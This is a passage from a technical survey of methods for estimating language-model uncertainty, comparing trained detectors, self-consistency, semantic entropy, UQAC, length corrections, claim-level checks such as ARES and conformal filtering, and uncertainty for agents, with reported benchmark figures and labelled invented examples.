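On the five sets of questions, TAD's mean PRR was 0.434, slightly above the 0.419 of sequence probability. That lead comes from the science questions, and without them both methods average about 0.41. On summaries and translations, TAD's mean was only 0.107, against 0.299 for sequence probability. On the longer news summaries, using TAD to decide which ones to reject was worse than choosing at random.

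Most of the other trained methods transferred even worse than TAD. LookBackLens fell to 0.267 on unseen questions and Sheeps to 0.312. The large gains on familiar tasks therefore depend heavily on labelled answers from the same dataset. If TAD had learned a general rule for how errors affect later text, it should have kept more of its advantage.

The 2024 version also transferred poorly, even though its test was easier because the training data included other summaries. For Llama 3 8B on the very short news summaries, PRR measured with AlignScore fell from 0.345 to 0.108, still above sequence probability's −0.153.

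One trained method appears to be an exception. In *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025) measured how far each token's internal representation lies from typical ones and fitted a linear regression to these distances. One version, SATRMD, scored 0.323 on the unseen summaries and translations, above sequence probability, although the text of the TAD paper describes all the trained methods as worse. Its lead comes from the longer news summaries, on which it scored 0.482. It scored only 0.248 on them when it was trained on that same dataset, so this surprising result needs replication.

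Combining several scores for the whole answer may transfer better. In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?*, Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard (2026) trained classifiers on up to about 20 uncertainty scores, including token probabilities, stated confidence and agreement between sampled answers. They tested four commercial models from Google and OpenAI. The best combination beat the best single score in 30 of 32 settings, and in 23 of 28 when its training data came from a related dataset. Its calibration error (ECE) never exceeded 0.06 on familiar datasets.

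Such combinations need more computation than TAD, however, because most of their benefit required generating ten extra answers to each question. Combining only the token-probability scores from a single answer helped little. The transfer tests also stayed within one type of task, such as moving from one set of mathematics questions to another, which is easier than moving from questions to translations.

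### When one score is both target and test

On nine of the eleven datasets, the automated score that provided TAD's training targets was also used to evaluate its test results. This can favour trained methods. For example, if AlignScore gives low scores to correct but long-winded answers, TAD can learn to assign those answers low confidence, and its test results will then look better because it reproduces AlignScore's mistake. Sequence probability is not trained on these scores, so it cannot learn the same mistake.

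The multiple-choice and mathematics questions provide a partial check, because their answers are graded against a known letter or number. Averaged over these two datasets, TAD had a PRR of 0.64 for Llama, compared with 0.42 for sequence probability, so AlignScore's errors cannot fully explain TAD's advantage over sequence probability. But Sheeps scored 0.66, and MIND, another classifier that reads internal states, scored 0.65. TAD leads the other trained methods for Llama only when the datasets with automated quality scores are included.

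The choice of target can matter a lot in the first version. Vazhentsev and colleagues tested Gemma 7b on questions about biomedical research and graded its answers by their word overlap with the reference. The PRR was 0.576 with the simple target and 0.007 after they added AlignScore to it. When they graded the answers with AlignScore instead, adding it to the target still lowered the PRR, from 0.242 to 0.064. On very short news summaries, the same change raised the PRR with both grading methods.

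Ilia and Aziz found that errors by automated judges can also change which uncertainty score looks best. When humans judged trivia answers by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, one measure of agreement between samples ranked first among seven scores and entropy ranked last. With inaccurate automated judges, the agreement measure fell to an average rank of 6.3 and entropy rose to 1.3.

More accurate judges caused less distortion on the whole, but judges of similar accuracy could still produce quite different rankings of uncertainty scores, because the effect also depends on which answers the judge gets wrong. Rejecting a correct answer that had high confidence makes an uncertainty score look worse than it is, while rejecting one that had low confidence makes it look better. Ilia and Aziz therefore recommend checking whether human and automated judgements produce the same ranking, as well as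 whether they agree on individual answers. In their tests, a small set of human labels was enough to tell good judges from bad ones.

They studied short answers and scores that need no training on labelled data, and did not use AlignScore as a judge. The effect on TAD could differ, because a method trained on a judge's errors may look better than it is. Human grades for a sample of the test answers would show how much of TAD's advantage remains.

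Chauhan and colleagues did part of this work for their own method. Two people graded 400 short answers, and the automated judge agreed with one of them 98.8% of the time and with the other 96.2%, about as often as they agreed with each other (97.5%). Large errors in the labels are therefore unlikely, but this does not directly test the ranking of the uncertainty scores.

### Pre-trained uncertainty heads

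Labelling individual claims avoids the shared target. In *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question*, Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) trained small add-on networks to predict whether each claim in an answer is false. These networks, called uncertainty heads, are separate from the model's attention heads. Each takes as input the attention weights on a few preceding tokens and the probabilities of the most likely tokens at each step. It marks which tokens belong to the claim, processes the text with a small transformer and averages the results over the claim. The language model stays unchanged.

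To create training data, the researchers generated texts such as biographies with each language model, then used GPT-4o to split them into claims and label the claims. Labelling the answers to 3,300 prompts cost about $100 per model. Correct and false claims in the same biography have different targets, which gives the head much better information about where an answer goes wrong than TAD does.

The results for Mistral 7B include tests on subjects absent from the training data. The values are areas under the precision-recall curve for detecting false claims. CCP is the strongest of the methods that require no training.

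| Subject | Random | CCP | Uncertainty head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies (used in training) | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Cities | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| Films | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| Landmarks | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.34 |

Heads trained only on English biographies for Gemma 2 9B also beat the untrained methods on Russian, Chinese and German biographies. The heads therefore transferred better than TAD did, but Shelmanov and colleagues did not compare the two methods. All these tests also asked for descriptions of well-known people or things, and none involved a change as large as the one from questions to translations.

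Shelmanov and colleagues' feature tests support the view that attention is more useful than the model's internal states. A head using attention weights and probabilities scored 64.2% on validation data, and adding the internal states lowered this to 58.9%, probably through overfitting. The best results used attention to between two and five preceding tokens. The transformer in the head can combine information across the whole text, so it could learn that one claim depends on another far away, but they did not test whether it does.

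Like TAD, the heads add about 5% to the running time. Their evaluation also has the same problem with automated judging. GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test claims using its own knowledge instead of a reference text, so a head may learn to reproduce GPT-4o's errors and score well for doing so.

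## Averaging over alternative reasoning paths

Sampling can estimate a model's confidence in an answer across all the reasoning chains it could write, though nobody can compute that confidence exactly. If the model answers the same question many times from scratch, more probable chains turn up more often, so the share of samples that end in a given answer estimates that answer's overall probability.

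In the earlier example, a model gave the answer 12 a probability of 0.99 after one chain but only 0.50 across all chains. In ten new attempts, the model might answer 12 five times, 15 three times and 18 twice, which also gives 12 a confidence of 0.5. The model makes its early choices anew in each attempt, so its uncertainty about an early step shows up as disagreement between the final answers.

### Self-consistency

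In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled 40 solutions to each question and chose the most common answer. With Google's PaLM-540B model, this raised accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level math problems. They designed the method to improve accuracy, but the share of samples that agree also serves as a confidence score.

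The estimate is rough when there are few samples. If an answer's true share is 0.5, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / k) for k samples, which is 0.22 for five samples and 0.08 for 40. Most experiments also sample at a temperature below 1, which favours likely tokens and usually makes the leading answer's share larger than it is in the model's own distribution.

Giving more likely chains more votes counts their probability twice, because they already appear more often among the samples. When Wang and colleagues weighted each PaLM solution by its sequence probability, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 74.4% to 59.9%. Correcting the weights for length brought it back to 74.1%. *When are likely answers right?* (2026) also found that plain majority voting beat probability weighting at low temperatures. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tried seven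 ways of weighting votes by confidence on eight models and five benchmarks. None of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a plain vote.

The most likely reasoning chain may also not lead to the most likely answer. Suppose one chain with a probability of 0.30 leads to answer A, while four chains with probabilities of 0.15 each lead to answer B. B then has a total probability of 0.60, twice that of A, even though the most likely chain leads to A. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin, 2026) argues on these grounds that sampling methods should favour answers that many plausible chains support, not chains that are individually likely.

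### Semantic entropy

Counting identical answers works for numbers and option letters, but in free text the same answer can be worded in many ways. In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) group the sampled answers by meaning, then measure how much the meanings vary by computing the entropy of their probabilities, called semantic entropy. A smaller language model checks each pair of answers, and two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question. On 300 answers the researchers labelled by hand, this check was right 92.7% of the time for trivia and 95.5% for questions about a passage.

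Suppose we ask a model ten times who wrote *Frankenstein*. It answers "Mary Shelley" four times, "It was Mary Shelley" three times, "Percy Shelley" twice and "Lord Byron" once. Treating the four wordings as different answers gives an entropy of 1.28. Grouping them by meaning gives shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, which lowers the entropy to 0.80. If all ten answers named the same person, the grouped entropy would be 0. Kuhn and colleagues use sequence probabilities instead of counts, but counts can be computed from the text alone.

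Generating the answers takes most of the compute. Comparing ten answers takes at most 45 pairwise checks by a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which is little compute compared with writing ten answers with a large model. Kuhn and colleagues found that fewer than 20 samples were often enough. For a reasoning model that writes thousands of tokens before each answer, even five or ten samples take a lot of compute, although they can run in parallel.

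### When every sample makes the same mistake

Sampling can show that a model might have answered differently, but it can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time. Sebastian Farquhar, who helped develop semantic entropy, acknowledged this limitation of the method in a University of Oxford statement (2024).

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how common such mistakes are. It defines an error as self-consistent if the model's most likely answer is wrong and 15 sampled answers all have the same meaning as that answer. Among Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but as many or slightly more self-consistent ones.

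Across four models and two sets of questions, semantic entropy had AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 when the wrong answers were inconsistent and 0.36 to 0.54 when they were self-consistent. This drop is almost guaranteed by definition, because the researchers selected the self-consistent errors for their lack of variation. Results for other methods are more informative. For Llama-3.1 8B on science questions, the AUROC of token probability fell from 0.82 to 0.63, so the model also appeared more certain of these errors within a single answer.

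A second model may help detect self-consistent errors. Llama-3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues trained a classifier on Llama-3.1 8B's internal states to detect its self-consistent errors on the science questions. Adding the internal states of a second model that read the same answers raised the classifier's AUROC from 0.79 to 0.87.

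But different models can share mistakes too. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family with three Claude models on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. The two smaller Claude models gave the same wrong answers as the GPT models more often than chance would explain.

Ding's main data came from 53 participants in a graduate computer science course, who collected 265,000 answers, 50 for each question and setting. The correlation between agreement and a correct majority answer was positive in every setting but never above 0.59. At least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77% of the GPQA cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The expected calibration error (ECE) of its agreement score was 0.41.

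These figures probably understate the benefit of averaging over reasoning chains, because the participants did not prompt GPT-4.1 to reason step by step. For the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, adding such a prompt lowered the ECE from 0.30 to 0.22. A control that shuffled the options showed that some of the agreement came from a preference for certain positions in the list.

More samples make the vote more reliable only if the right answer is the most common one. If a model gives the right answer in 40% of attempts and one particular wrong answer in 50%, a vote over many attempts will almost always be wrong. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that such losses are common on hard questions. Voting lowered the chance of being right on 56.6% of the GPQA Diamond questions for one small model and 65.7% for another. Average accuracy can still rise because voting helps on the remaining questions.

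Reasoning itself makes wrong answers more alike. Althoubi compared two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off, which keeps the parameters and the training identical. Each model answered every problem eight times, and he calculated the chance that two randomly chosen wrong answers to the same problem would match:

C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Here n is the number of wrong answers and nₐ is the number that give wrong answer a. If three of four wrong answers are the same, C is 6/12, or 0.5. On 500 competition mathematics problems, reasoning raised the average C from 0.38 to 0.51 in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 0.30 to 0.49 in the 32-billion-parameter model. C rose in all ten comparisons across five benchmarks. It also rose on problems that the models got wrong at least twice in each mode, so the increase isn't due only to reasoning leaving a different set of problems unsolved.

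The effect on voting was small because reasoning also made errors less common. The share of problems on which fewer than half the answers were right fell from 36.9% to 13.6%. However, the errors a reasoning model still makes are harder to detect by sampling again and using agreement as a confidence score.

### How UQAC works

Li and colleagues tried to approximate the sum over chains without writing any new ones. Their method, UQAC (Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain), varies a few tokens in the response the model has already written. It has four steps:

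1. Trace the answer back. Starting from the answer tokens, UQAC combines the cleaned attention weights of the 16 most concentrated heads and selects up to three earlier tokens with the highest total weight, ignoring common function words. It then repeats the search from those tokens until it finds no new ones in the reasoning chain. The selected tokens usually make up less than a tenth of the response.
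2. Filter them. UQAC compares the model's internal states at the selected tokens with those at the answer tokens and keeps the ten most similar tokens at most.
3. Swap them. For each remaining token, UQAC looks for alternatives to which the model gave a probability above 1%. It swaps in one alternative at a time and leaves all other tokens unchanged. This produces about seven versions of the chain on average, including the original.
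4. Add up the versions. For each version, UQAC multiplies the probabilities of the kept tokens and the answer tokens, and the sum of these products is its confidence in the answer.

Suppose a model writes that a hall has 8 rows of 5 seats and therefore 40 seats, and then answers 40. It gave "8" a probability of 0.70 and "6" a probability of 0.25, and it was 99% certain of "40" both times. If UQAC keeps "8" and the first "40", the original version contributes 0.70 × 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.686. After "6 rows of 5 seats", the first "40" might have a probability of only 0.02 and the answer 0.95, so this version adds 0.25 × 0.02 × 0.95 = 0.005. UQAC's confidence is 0.69, much lower than the 0.99 the model gave its final answer. (These numbers are invented.)

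The result depends on whether the filter keeps the doubtful token. If UQAC keeps the first "40" but not the "8", its confidence is 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.98. If a token's probability is above 0.99, its alternatives share less than 0.01, so none of them can pass the 1% threshold. Li and colleagues observe that the selected tokens often have probabilities this high. After an early mistake, the later tokens that fit it may all be nearly certain, in which case UQAC has no alternatives to swap in unless it has kept the mistaken token. The filter may make this lack of alternatives more likely, because it tends to select tokens that resemble the answer, such as earlier statements of the same number.

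Because UQAC leaves the other tokens unchanged, it also can't reach the same answer by a different route, as a fresh sample could. After "6 rows", a model would normally go on to calculate 30 or correct the mistake, but UQAC measures only how well the old text fits the new token.

### Calibration and ranking on nine models

Li and colleagues tested UQAC on the same nine small models used to test the raw probabilities. They used GSM8K, MATH, which has harder problems, and BBH, which has a mix of reasoning tasks. The table gives averages over the nine models, in percent. "Product only" is the product of the probabilities of the filtered tokens and the answer, without the swaps.

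| Score | GSM8K AUROC | GSM8K ECE | MATH AUROC | MATH ECE | BBH AUROC | BBH ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the final answer | 60.7 | 48.4 | 73.9 | 43.7 | 66.1 | 38.1 |
| Probability of the whole response | 66.7 | 50.0 | 79.0 | 50.0 | 63.6 | 45.3 |
| Self-consistency, five samples | 66.4 | 28.9 | 79.5 | 15.8 | 79.5 | 31.6 |
| UQAC, product only | 60.7 | 28.0 | 68.0 | 21.6 | 65.1 | 22.1 |
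| UQAC, full sum | 61.3 | 33.6 | 69.5 | 25.8 | 66.7 | 24.2 |

UQAC lowered ECE on all three datasets, including from 48.4% to 33.6% on GSM8K and from 43.7% to 25.8% on MATH. Self-consistency did better than UQAC on GSM8K (28.9%) and MATH (15.8%) but worse on BBH. UQAC's advantage is that it adds only slightly to the running time, while self-consistency requires generating five responses.

UQAC was only slightly better than the final answer's probability at telling right answers from wrong ones on GSM8K and BBH, where its AUROC was 0.6 percentage points higher, and it was worse on MATH, where its AUROC was 4.4 points lower. Self-consistency had a higher AUROC than UQAC on all three datasets. On GSM8K, it did better for seven of the nine models, and the two exceptions were Gemma models. Self-consistency's AUROC for Gemma-2-2B was 38.8%, which is worse than chance, and it varied widely between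 repeated test selections, which suggests a problem with that measurement.

The better calibration comes from multiplying the answer's probability by those of up to ten other tokens, which lowers a score that was far too high. Averaging over alternatives doesn't contribute to it. Without any swaps, the product of the filtered tokens' probabilities had a lower ECE than the full sum on every dataset. Each swap can only add to the total, which raises confidence again. The swaps improve ranking slightly, by 0.6 to 1.6 points of AUROC.

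The attention weights also contributed little. In a test on three of the smallest models, Li and colleagues skipped the tracing and applied the similarity filter to the whole response. AUROC fell by 1.0 to 1.8 points. ECE did not change on GSM8K but rose by 2.6 points on MATH and 0.9 points on BBH.

### Equal numbers of right and wrong answers

In each of these tests by Li and colleagues, half the answers were right, so a model that gives every answer a confidence of 1 has an ECE of 50%. If the same model were right 90% of the time in ordinary use, its ECE there would be 10%.

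Balancing a test to have equal numbers of right and wrong answers can make a perfectly calibrated score look overconfident. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right and gives 500 of its answers a confidence of 0.9, of which 450 are right and 50 wrong. To balance the test, the researchers keep all 100 wrong answers and a random 100 of the 900 right ones. About 50 right and 50 wrong answers from the 0.9 group remain, so its accuracy drops to 50%, 40 percentage points below its confidence.

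A balanced test therefore rewards methods that lower confidence, whether or not the lower values are realistic. For example, a score that is always 0.98 would have an ECE of 48% on such a test, and a score that is always 0.84 would have an ECE of 34%. These are close to the GSM8K results for the final answer's probability and for UQAC, respectively. If the model were right 95% of the time, the ECEs would be 3% and 11%, so the 0.98 score would do better. Without results at each model's natural accuracy, we can't tell how much of UQAC's improvement would carry over to ordinary use.

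Li and colleagues also report that UQAC was worse calibrated on more accurate models, with an average correlation of 0.76 between accuracy and ECE. The balanced test may explain this, because on it every model is right only half the time, even one whose usual accuracy would justify high confidence.

AUROC avoids this problem because it compares right answers with wrong ones, so changing their proportions does not systematically change the result. The evidence that UQAC ranks answers about as well as simpler scores is therefore stronger than the evidence that it is better calibrated.

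### Answer length as a confounder

Ranking has a different weakness, which also affected whole-response probability and *TokUR*. Wrong answers are often longer than right ones, so any score that falls with length can look informative even if it measures nothing else. UQAC uses at most ten tokens of the reasoning, so it benefits less from length.

Dividing by length does not fully remove the effect of length on uncertainty scores. In *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025), uncertainty based on sequence probability rose with length, while perplexity and mean token entropy, which are both averages over tokens, generally fell. The paper's correction fits a straight line that predicts uncertainty from length, then subtracts the prediction from the actual score. For example, if the line predicts 1.0 for 100 tokens and 2.0 for 200, a 100-token answer with a score of 1.2 is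 corrected to +0.2 and a 200-token answer with a score of 1.7 to −0.3, so the longer answer changes from the more uncertain of the two to the less uncertain.

Removing all effects of length would discard useful information where longer answers really are worse. Translation quality hardly depended on length, but accuracy on GSM8K fell as answers got longer. For such tasks, the method fits another line that predicts quality from length, using labelled answers, and adds that trend back:

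corrected uncertainty = uncertainty − uncertainty predicted from length − quality predicted from length

On GSM8K, this raised the prediction rejection ratio (PRR) of perplexity by 0.09 on average but did not change that of sequence probability, probably because sequence probability already penalised long answers, which suits these problems, while perplexity favoured them. On translations, where a penalty for length is unjustified, the PRR of sequence probability rose by 0.09 to 0.18, depending on the quality measure. Vashurin and colleagues warn that a straight line may be too simple for multi-step reasoning.

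Comparing answers of similar length shows how much a score detects besides length. Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) did this in *U-Space* for three recent open-weight reasoning models from Google, Alibaba and Mistral on four benchmarks. They sorted the answers into ten groups by length, calculated AUROC within each group and averaged the results. The table shows part of their comparison, in percent.

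| Score | AUROC, all answers | AUROC, similar lengths |
|---|---|---|
| Length alone | 68.6 | 52.4 |
| *TokUR* | 69.6 | 60.2 |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 67.8 | 66.0 |
| Mean token entropy, one answer | 67.3 | 65.9 |
| U-Lens | 71.1 | 69.3 |

Length alone did better than semantic entropy until the researchers compared answers of similar length, when it fell to barely better than chance. *TokUR* lost more than nine points, which fits the earlier evidence that much of its signal comes from length. The researchers' own method, U-Lens, multiplies mean token entropy by a measure of how strongly the model's internal state after reasoning resembles its representations of words for doubt.

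Length is a better confidence signal on some tasks than on others. Braun and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Siddartha Devic and colleagues, which found it useful in models trained to reason. Devic and colleagues attribute the signal to reasoning training, but Althoubi disagrees. On open-ended mathematics problems, he found that length worked about equally well with Qwen3's reasoning mode on and off, and the strongest result in his experiments came from a model without reasoning training. He attributes the difference between the studies to the answer format, since the advantage of reasoning models appeared on multiple-choice questions.

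The length-matched results also weaken the case for sampling. On these benchmarks, semantic entropy needed ten complete answers to each question, but its AUROC for predicting errors was only 0.1 percentage points higher than that of mean token entropy, which is computed from the token probabilities of a single answer.

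## Carrying uncertainty across reasoning steps, claims and actions

Unlike most tokens, a whole claim can be true or false, and a reader can name its premises. For example, "The train arrives at 17:00" depends on the departure time and the length of the journey. Methods that work with steps or claims therefore don't have to guess dependencies from attention. But they need a reliable way to split the text into claims and, in most cases, to decide which claims depend on which.

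### The Recurrent Confidence Chain

Mao and Venkat (2026), in *Recurrent Confidence Chain*, give each reasoning step a confidence and combine it with a running value. They first compute attention weights, summing to 1, between each token in one step and the tokens in the next. They keep only links with a weight above 0.5, so each earlier token can have at most one. The confidence of the new step, q(i), is the average probability of the tokens at the ends of these links. The running confidence starts at q(1) and then follows

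p(i) = d × q(i) + (1 − d) × p(i − 1)

The last value is the confidence in the answer. Attention only selects which tokens count towards q(i). The share of earlier confidence that carries over is always 1 − d, whether or not the new step uses the previous one.

Mao and Venkat found that values of d between 0.2 and 0.6 usually worked best. With d = 0.4 and ten steps, the first step has a weight of 0.6⁹, or about 1%, and the last has a weight of 40%. Suppose the first step has a confidence of 0.3 and the other nine have 0.95. The final confidence is 0.94, almost the same as if all ten steps had 0.95. If the doubtful step comes last, the final confidence is 0.69. The formula therefore gives very little weight to an early error, although the most text can depend on it. If every later step depends on the first and the model never corrects itself, confidence in the answer should be no higher than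 about 0.3.

Other weighted averages share part of this problem because they can't represent uncertainty that accumulates across steps. Oh, Park and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* that a weighted average of step uncertainties can never exceed the uncertainty of the most uncertain step, which can never exceed the sum over all steps.

The chain nevertheless had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) in three of four tests. The table gives ECE in percent on mathematics questions from the Chinese college entrance exam and on CLadder, a set of questions about cause and effect.

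| Score | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | Qwen3-8B, CLadder | Gemma3-12B, mathematics | Gemma3-12B, CLadder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the final answer | 18.95 | 21.21 | 18.84 | 20.20 |
| Average token probability | 14.04 | 12.57 | 14.25 | 11.31 |
| Self-consistency | 12.19 | 11.42 | 13.71 | 15.28 |
| UQAC, which varies a few key tokens | 10.07 | 6.36 | 13.35 | 10.10 |
| Recurrent Confidence Chain | 3.63 | 5.13 | 5.07 | 11.00 |

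A low ECE doesn't show that the method separates right answers from wrong ones, and Mao and Venkat report neither accuracy nor AUROC. They report negative log-likelihood, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability a score assigns to the actual outcome (the answer being right or wrong). For Qwen on CLadder, it was 0.549 for the chain and 0.552 for the plain average of token probabilities. If Qwen were right 76% of the time, a constant confidence of 0.76 would do equally well, at 0.55. For Gemma on CLadder, the plain average did better than the chain (0.494 against 0.530). Mao and Venkat also seem to have compared values of d on their test questions, which would favour their method.

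Another option is to rely on the model's internal state to carry uncertainty forward. The U-Lens score of Braun and colleagues does this by measuring signs of doubt in that state only after the reasoning has ended. If signs of doubt about an early step have faded by then, the score will miss them. The same tool can also map each token's association with ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence or general doubt, which helps to locate where doubt arose.

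### Checking claims without their doubtful premises

Software that checks a solution can make the same mistake as the model that wrote it. If it sees a false step and then a later step that follows logically from it, it may accept the later one. You, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains*, try to prevent this with a method called ARES, which sometimes removes a doubtful claim before checking the claims after it. A second language model acts as the judge and rates how strongly a set of premises supports a claim, from 0 to 1. The procedure has four steps:

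1. Start with the statements given in the question, and keep each with a preset probability (0.95 in the main tests).
2. Ask the judge how strongly the kept statements support the first claim in the solution. If the rating is 0.8, keep the claim with a probability of 0.8.
3. Do the same for each later claim, using only the statements and claims kept so far.
4. Repeat the whole process many times and average the ratings for each claim.

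Suppose a poster says that a hall has 200 seats and that the band costs $1,000. The ticket price looks like $8, but the print is smudged. A model writes the four claims below. For simplicity, the example always keeps the poster's statements, and claims 2 and 3 each rest directly on the claim before. (The ratings are invented.)

| Claim | Rating if the previous claim is kept | Rating if it is dropped | ARES score |
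|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A ticket costs $8 | 0.60 | – | 0.600 |
| 2. A full hall brings in $1,600 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.590 |
| 3. After paying the band, $600 is left | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.581 |
| 4. A half-full hall holds 100 people | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.980 |

The judge keeps claim 1 in 60% of runs, so claim 2 scores 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.59. Claim 3 scores 0.59 × 0.95 + 0.41 × 0.05 = 0.581. Doubt about the price lowers the scores for both sums of money but doesn't affect the score for the number of people. If the Recurrent Confidence Chain used the ratings in the second column with d = 0.4, its running confidence would be 0.82 at claim 3, which is too high, and 0.89 at claim 4, which is too low.

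The calculation has the same form as the earlier equation for unconditional confidence, but uses the judge's ratings with and without the premise in place of a and b. Each claim therefore gets its own values. The match isn't exact because b is the chance that a claim is true when the earlier one is false, whereas the judge rates only whether the remaining premises support the claim. The judge therefore gives a true claim a low score if those premises don't support it.

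You and colleagues prove a guarantee about the number of runs, N. For m claims, if

N ≥ ln(2m/δ) / (2ε²)

then, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, every estimated score is within ε of the score that infinitely many runs would give. For ten claims, with ε and δ both set to 0.1, this takes 265 runs. The proof requires independent runs and ratings between 0 and 1, but it makes no assumption about the quality of the judge. It bounds only the sampling error. If the judge wrongly gives every step a rating of 1, ARES will give every step a score of 1, and the guarantee will still hold.

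You et al. tested how well ARES separates sound steps from unsound ones, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The table gives macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each of the two classes and averages the results. The last column gives the results when the judge reads the whole chain and rates all steps at once.

| Dataset | ARES | All earlier claims as premises | Given statements only | Whole chain at once |
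|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRMBench (mathematics) | 0.640 | 0.596 | 0.484 | 0.643 |
| DeltaBench (long reasoning chains) | 0.708 | 0.699 | 0.594 | 0.381 |
| ClaimTrees (artificial logic) | 0.903 | 0.491 | 0.619 | 0.628 |
| CaptainCookRecipes (cooking steps) | 0.633 | 0.428 | 0.589 | 0.530 |

ARES outperforms the other methods by a wide margin on ClaimTrees, which the researchers built to contain errors that spread. They removed one rule from the question and labelled every claim that relied on it as unsound. In one example, a chain uses a nonexistent rule to derive SG and then correctly applies a real rule to SG. The judge rated the second step 1.00 when given all earlier claims as premises, while ARES rated it 0.00. On artificial chains of up to 50 steps, ARES kept a macro-F1 of at least 0.89, while the other methods fell to between 0.30 and 0.40.

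On the first two datasets, ARES is at best slightly ahead of the strongest alternative. You et al. explain that errors spread less in these datasets and that the labels do not always mark the errors that do spread. This fits the earlier experiments, in which models bypassed or corrected most altered steps. The results also depend on the judge. With the smaller Qwen3-4B, which often accepted whatever claim came next, ARES had the highest macro-F1 only on ClaimTrees.

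ARES also needs many calls to the judge, although reusing ratings when the same premises come up again reduced the number of ratings to between 3% and 31% of what the formula requires. Loosening ε to 0.4 cuts the runs for ten claims from 265 to 17. This lowered macro-F1 on PRMBench from 0.640 to 0.595 but made little difference on the artificial chains.

### Removing claims to reach a target error rate

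Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses examples with known outcomes to choose a cut-off with a guaranteed error rate. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) applied it to language models by deleting an answer's least certain claims. The method could guarantee that 80% to 90% of answers were correct while keeping most of the text.

Their method judges each claim separately, which suits biographies better than calculations. In the ticket example, it might delete the doubtful price but keep the $1,600 that depends on it. In *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025) therefore set a stricter standard, requiring each remaining claim to follow from the claims before it, the question and accepted background knowledge.

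They ask GPT-4o to draw a graph with an arrow from each premise to the claims that use it. They also generate five alternative answers and set each claim's risk to the share that omit it, so a claim that appears in three of the five has a risk of 0.4. The method deletes every claim whose risk is above a chosen cut-off, then every claim that depends on a deleted one. Suppose the four ticket claims have risks of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0. With a cut-off of 0.3, filtering each claim separately would delete only the price and leave both sums without support. The graph method would also delete the two sums, leaving only the claim about the half-full hall.

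To choose the cut-off, the method needs a set of answers that people have checked. With 49 such answers and a target error rate α of 10%, it takes the loosest cut-off at which at least 45 of the filtered answers contain no unsupported or false claim. For n checked answers, the guarantee for a new one is

1 − α ≤ P(filtered answer meets the standard) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

In the example, the probability lies between 90% and 92%. The lower limit holds even if the graphs are wrong, because it requires only that the new question and the checked ones be exchangeable (roughly, that they come from the same source). The upper limit also requires valid graphs and at least one error in every original answer.

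The guarantee is an average over questions, so hard questions may fail more often than easy ones. It also doesn't ensure that much of the answer remains after filtering, since an empty answer counts as correct. The people who check the answers decide what counts as correct. For the main experiments, Rubin-Toles and colleagues used a less laborious form of checking that assumed the graphs were right. When people judged the filtered mathematics answers directly, the results still fell within the limits. On a second dataset of word problems, which had only labels from the less laborious checking, the error rates did not always match the target.

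On competition mathematics, the graph method kept close to 80% of the claims at 90% correctness and nearly 90% of them at 85% correctness. At the 10% error target, 64% of the error-free answers contained a correct final result, the same share as with separate filtering. The graph method helped more when GPT made a second attempt by completing an answer filtered at a 5% error target. GPT's error rate fell from 28% to 10% with the graph method, compared with 26% with separate filtering.

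One of the scoring rules passes confidence backwards, from conclusions to premises. It averages a claim's own risk with the median risk of the claims that follow from it, so a premise looks safer if its consequences look safe. This rule kept more claims at the strictest targets. It could also make a false premise look safe, but only if the same false consequences keep appearing in the alternative answers.

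The graphs are the main practical weakness. GPT-4o had trouble with long solutions containing many claims, and its graphs for biographies contained circular links and made no sense. Treating claims separately may be better for such texts.

### Uncertainty when a model acts

An agent is a language model that takes actions, such as running commands or searching the web, and sees each result before choosing the next action. Estimating whether the whole task will succeed is harder than estimating whether one step will. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) shows that even perfectly calibrated confidence in each step is not enough to work out the chance that the whole task succeeds. Suppose a task has two steps, and both succeed only if the same coin lands heads. A confidence of 0.5 is right for each step, and multiplying the two gives 0.25, but the task succeeds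 half the time. If the second step succeeds only on tails instead, the product is still 0.25, but the task never succeeds.

For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation of ρ between them, the exact chance that both succeed is

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

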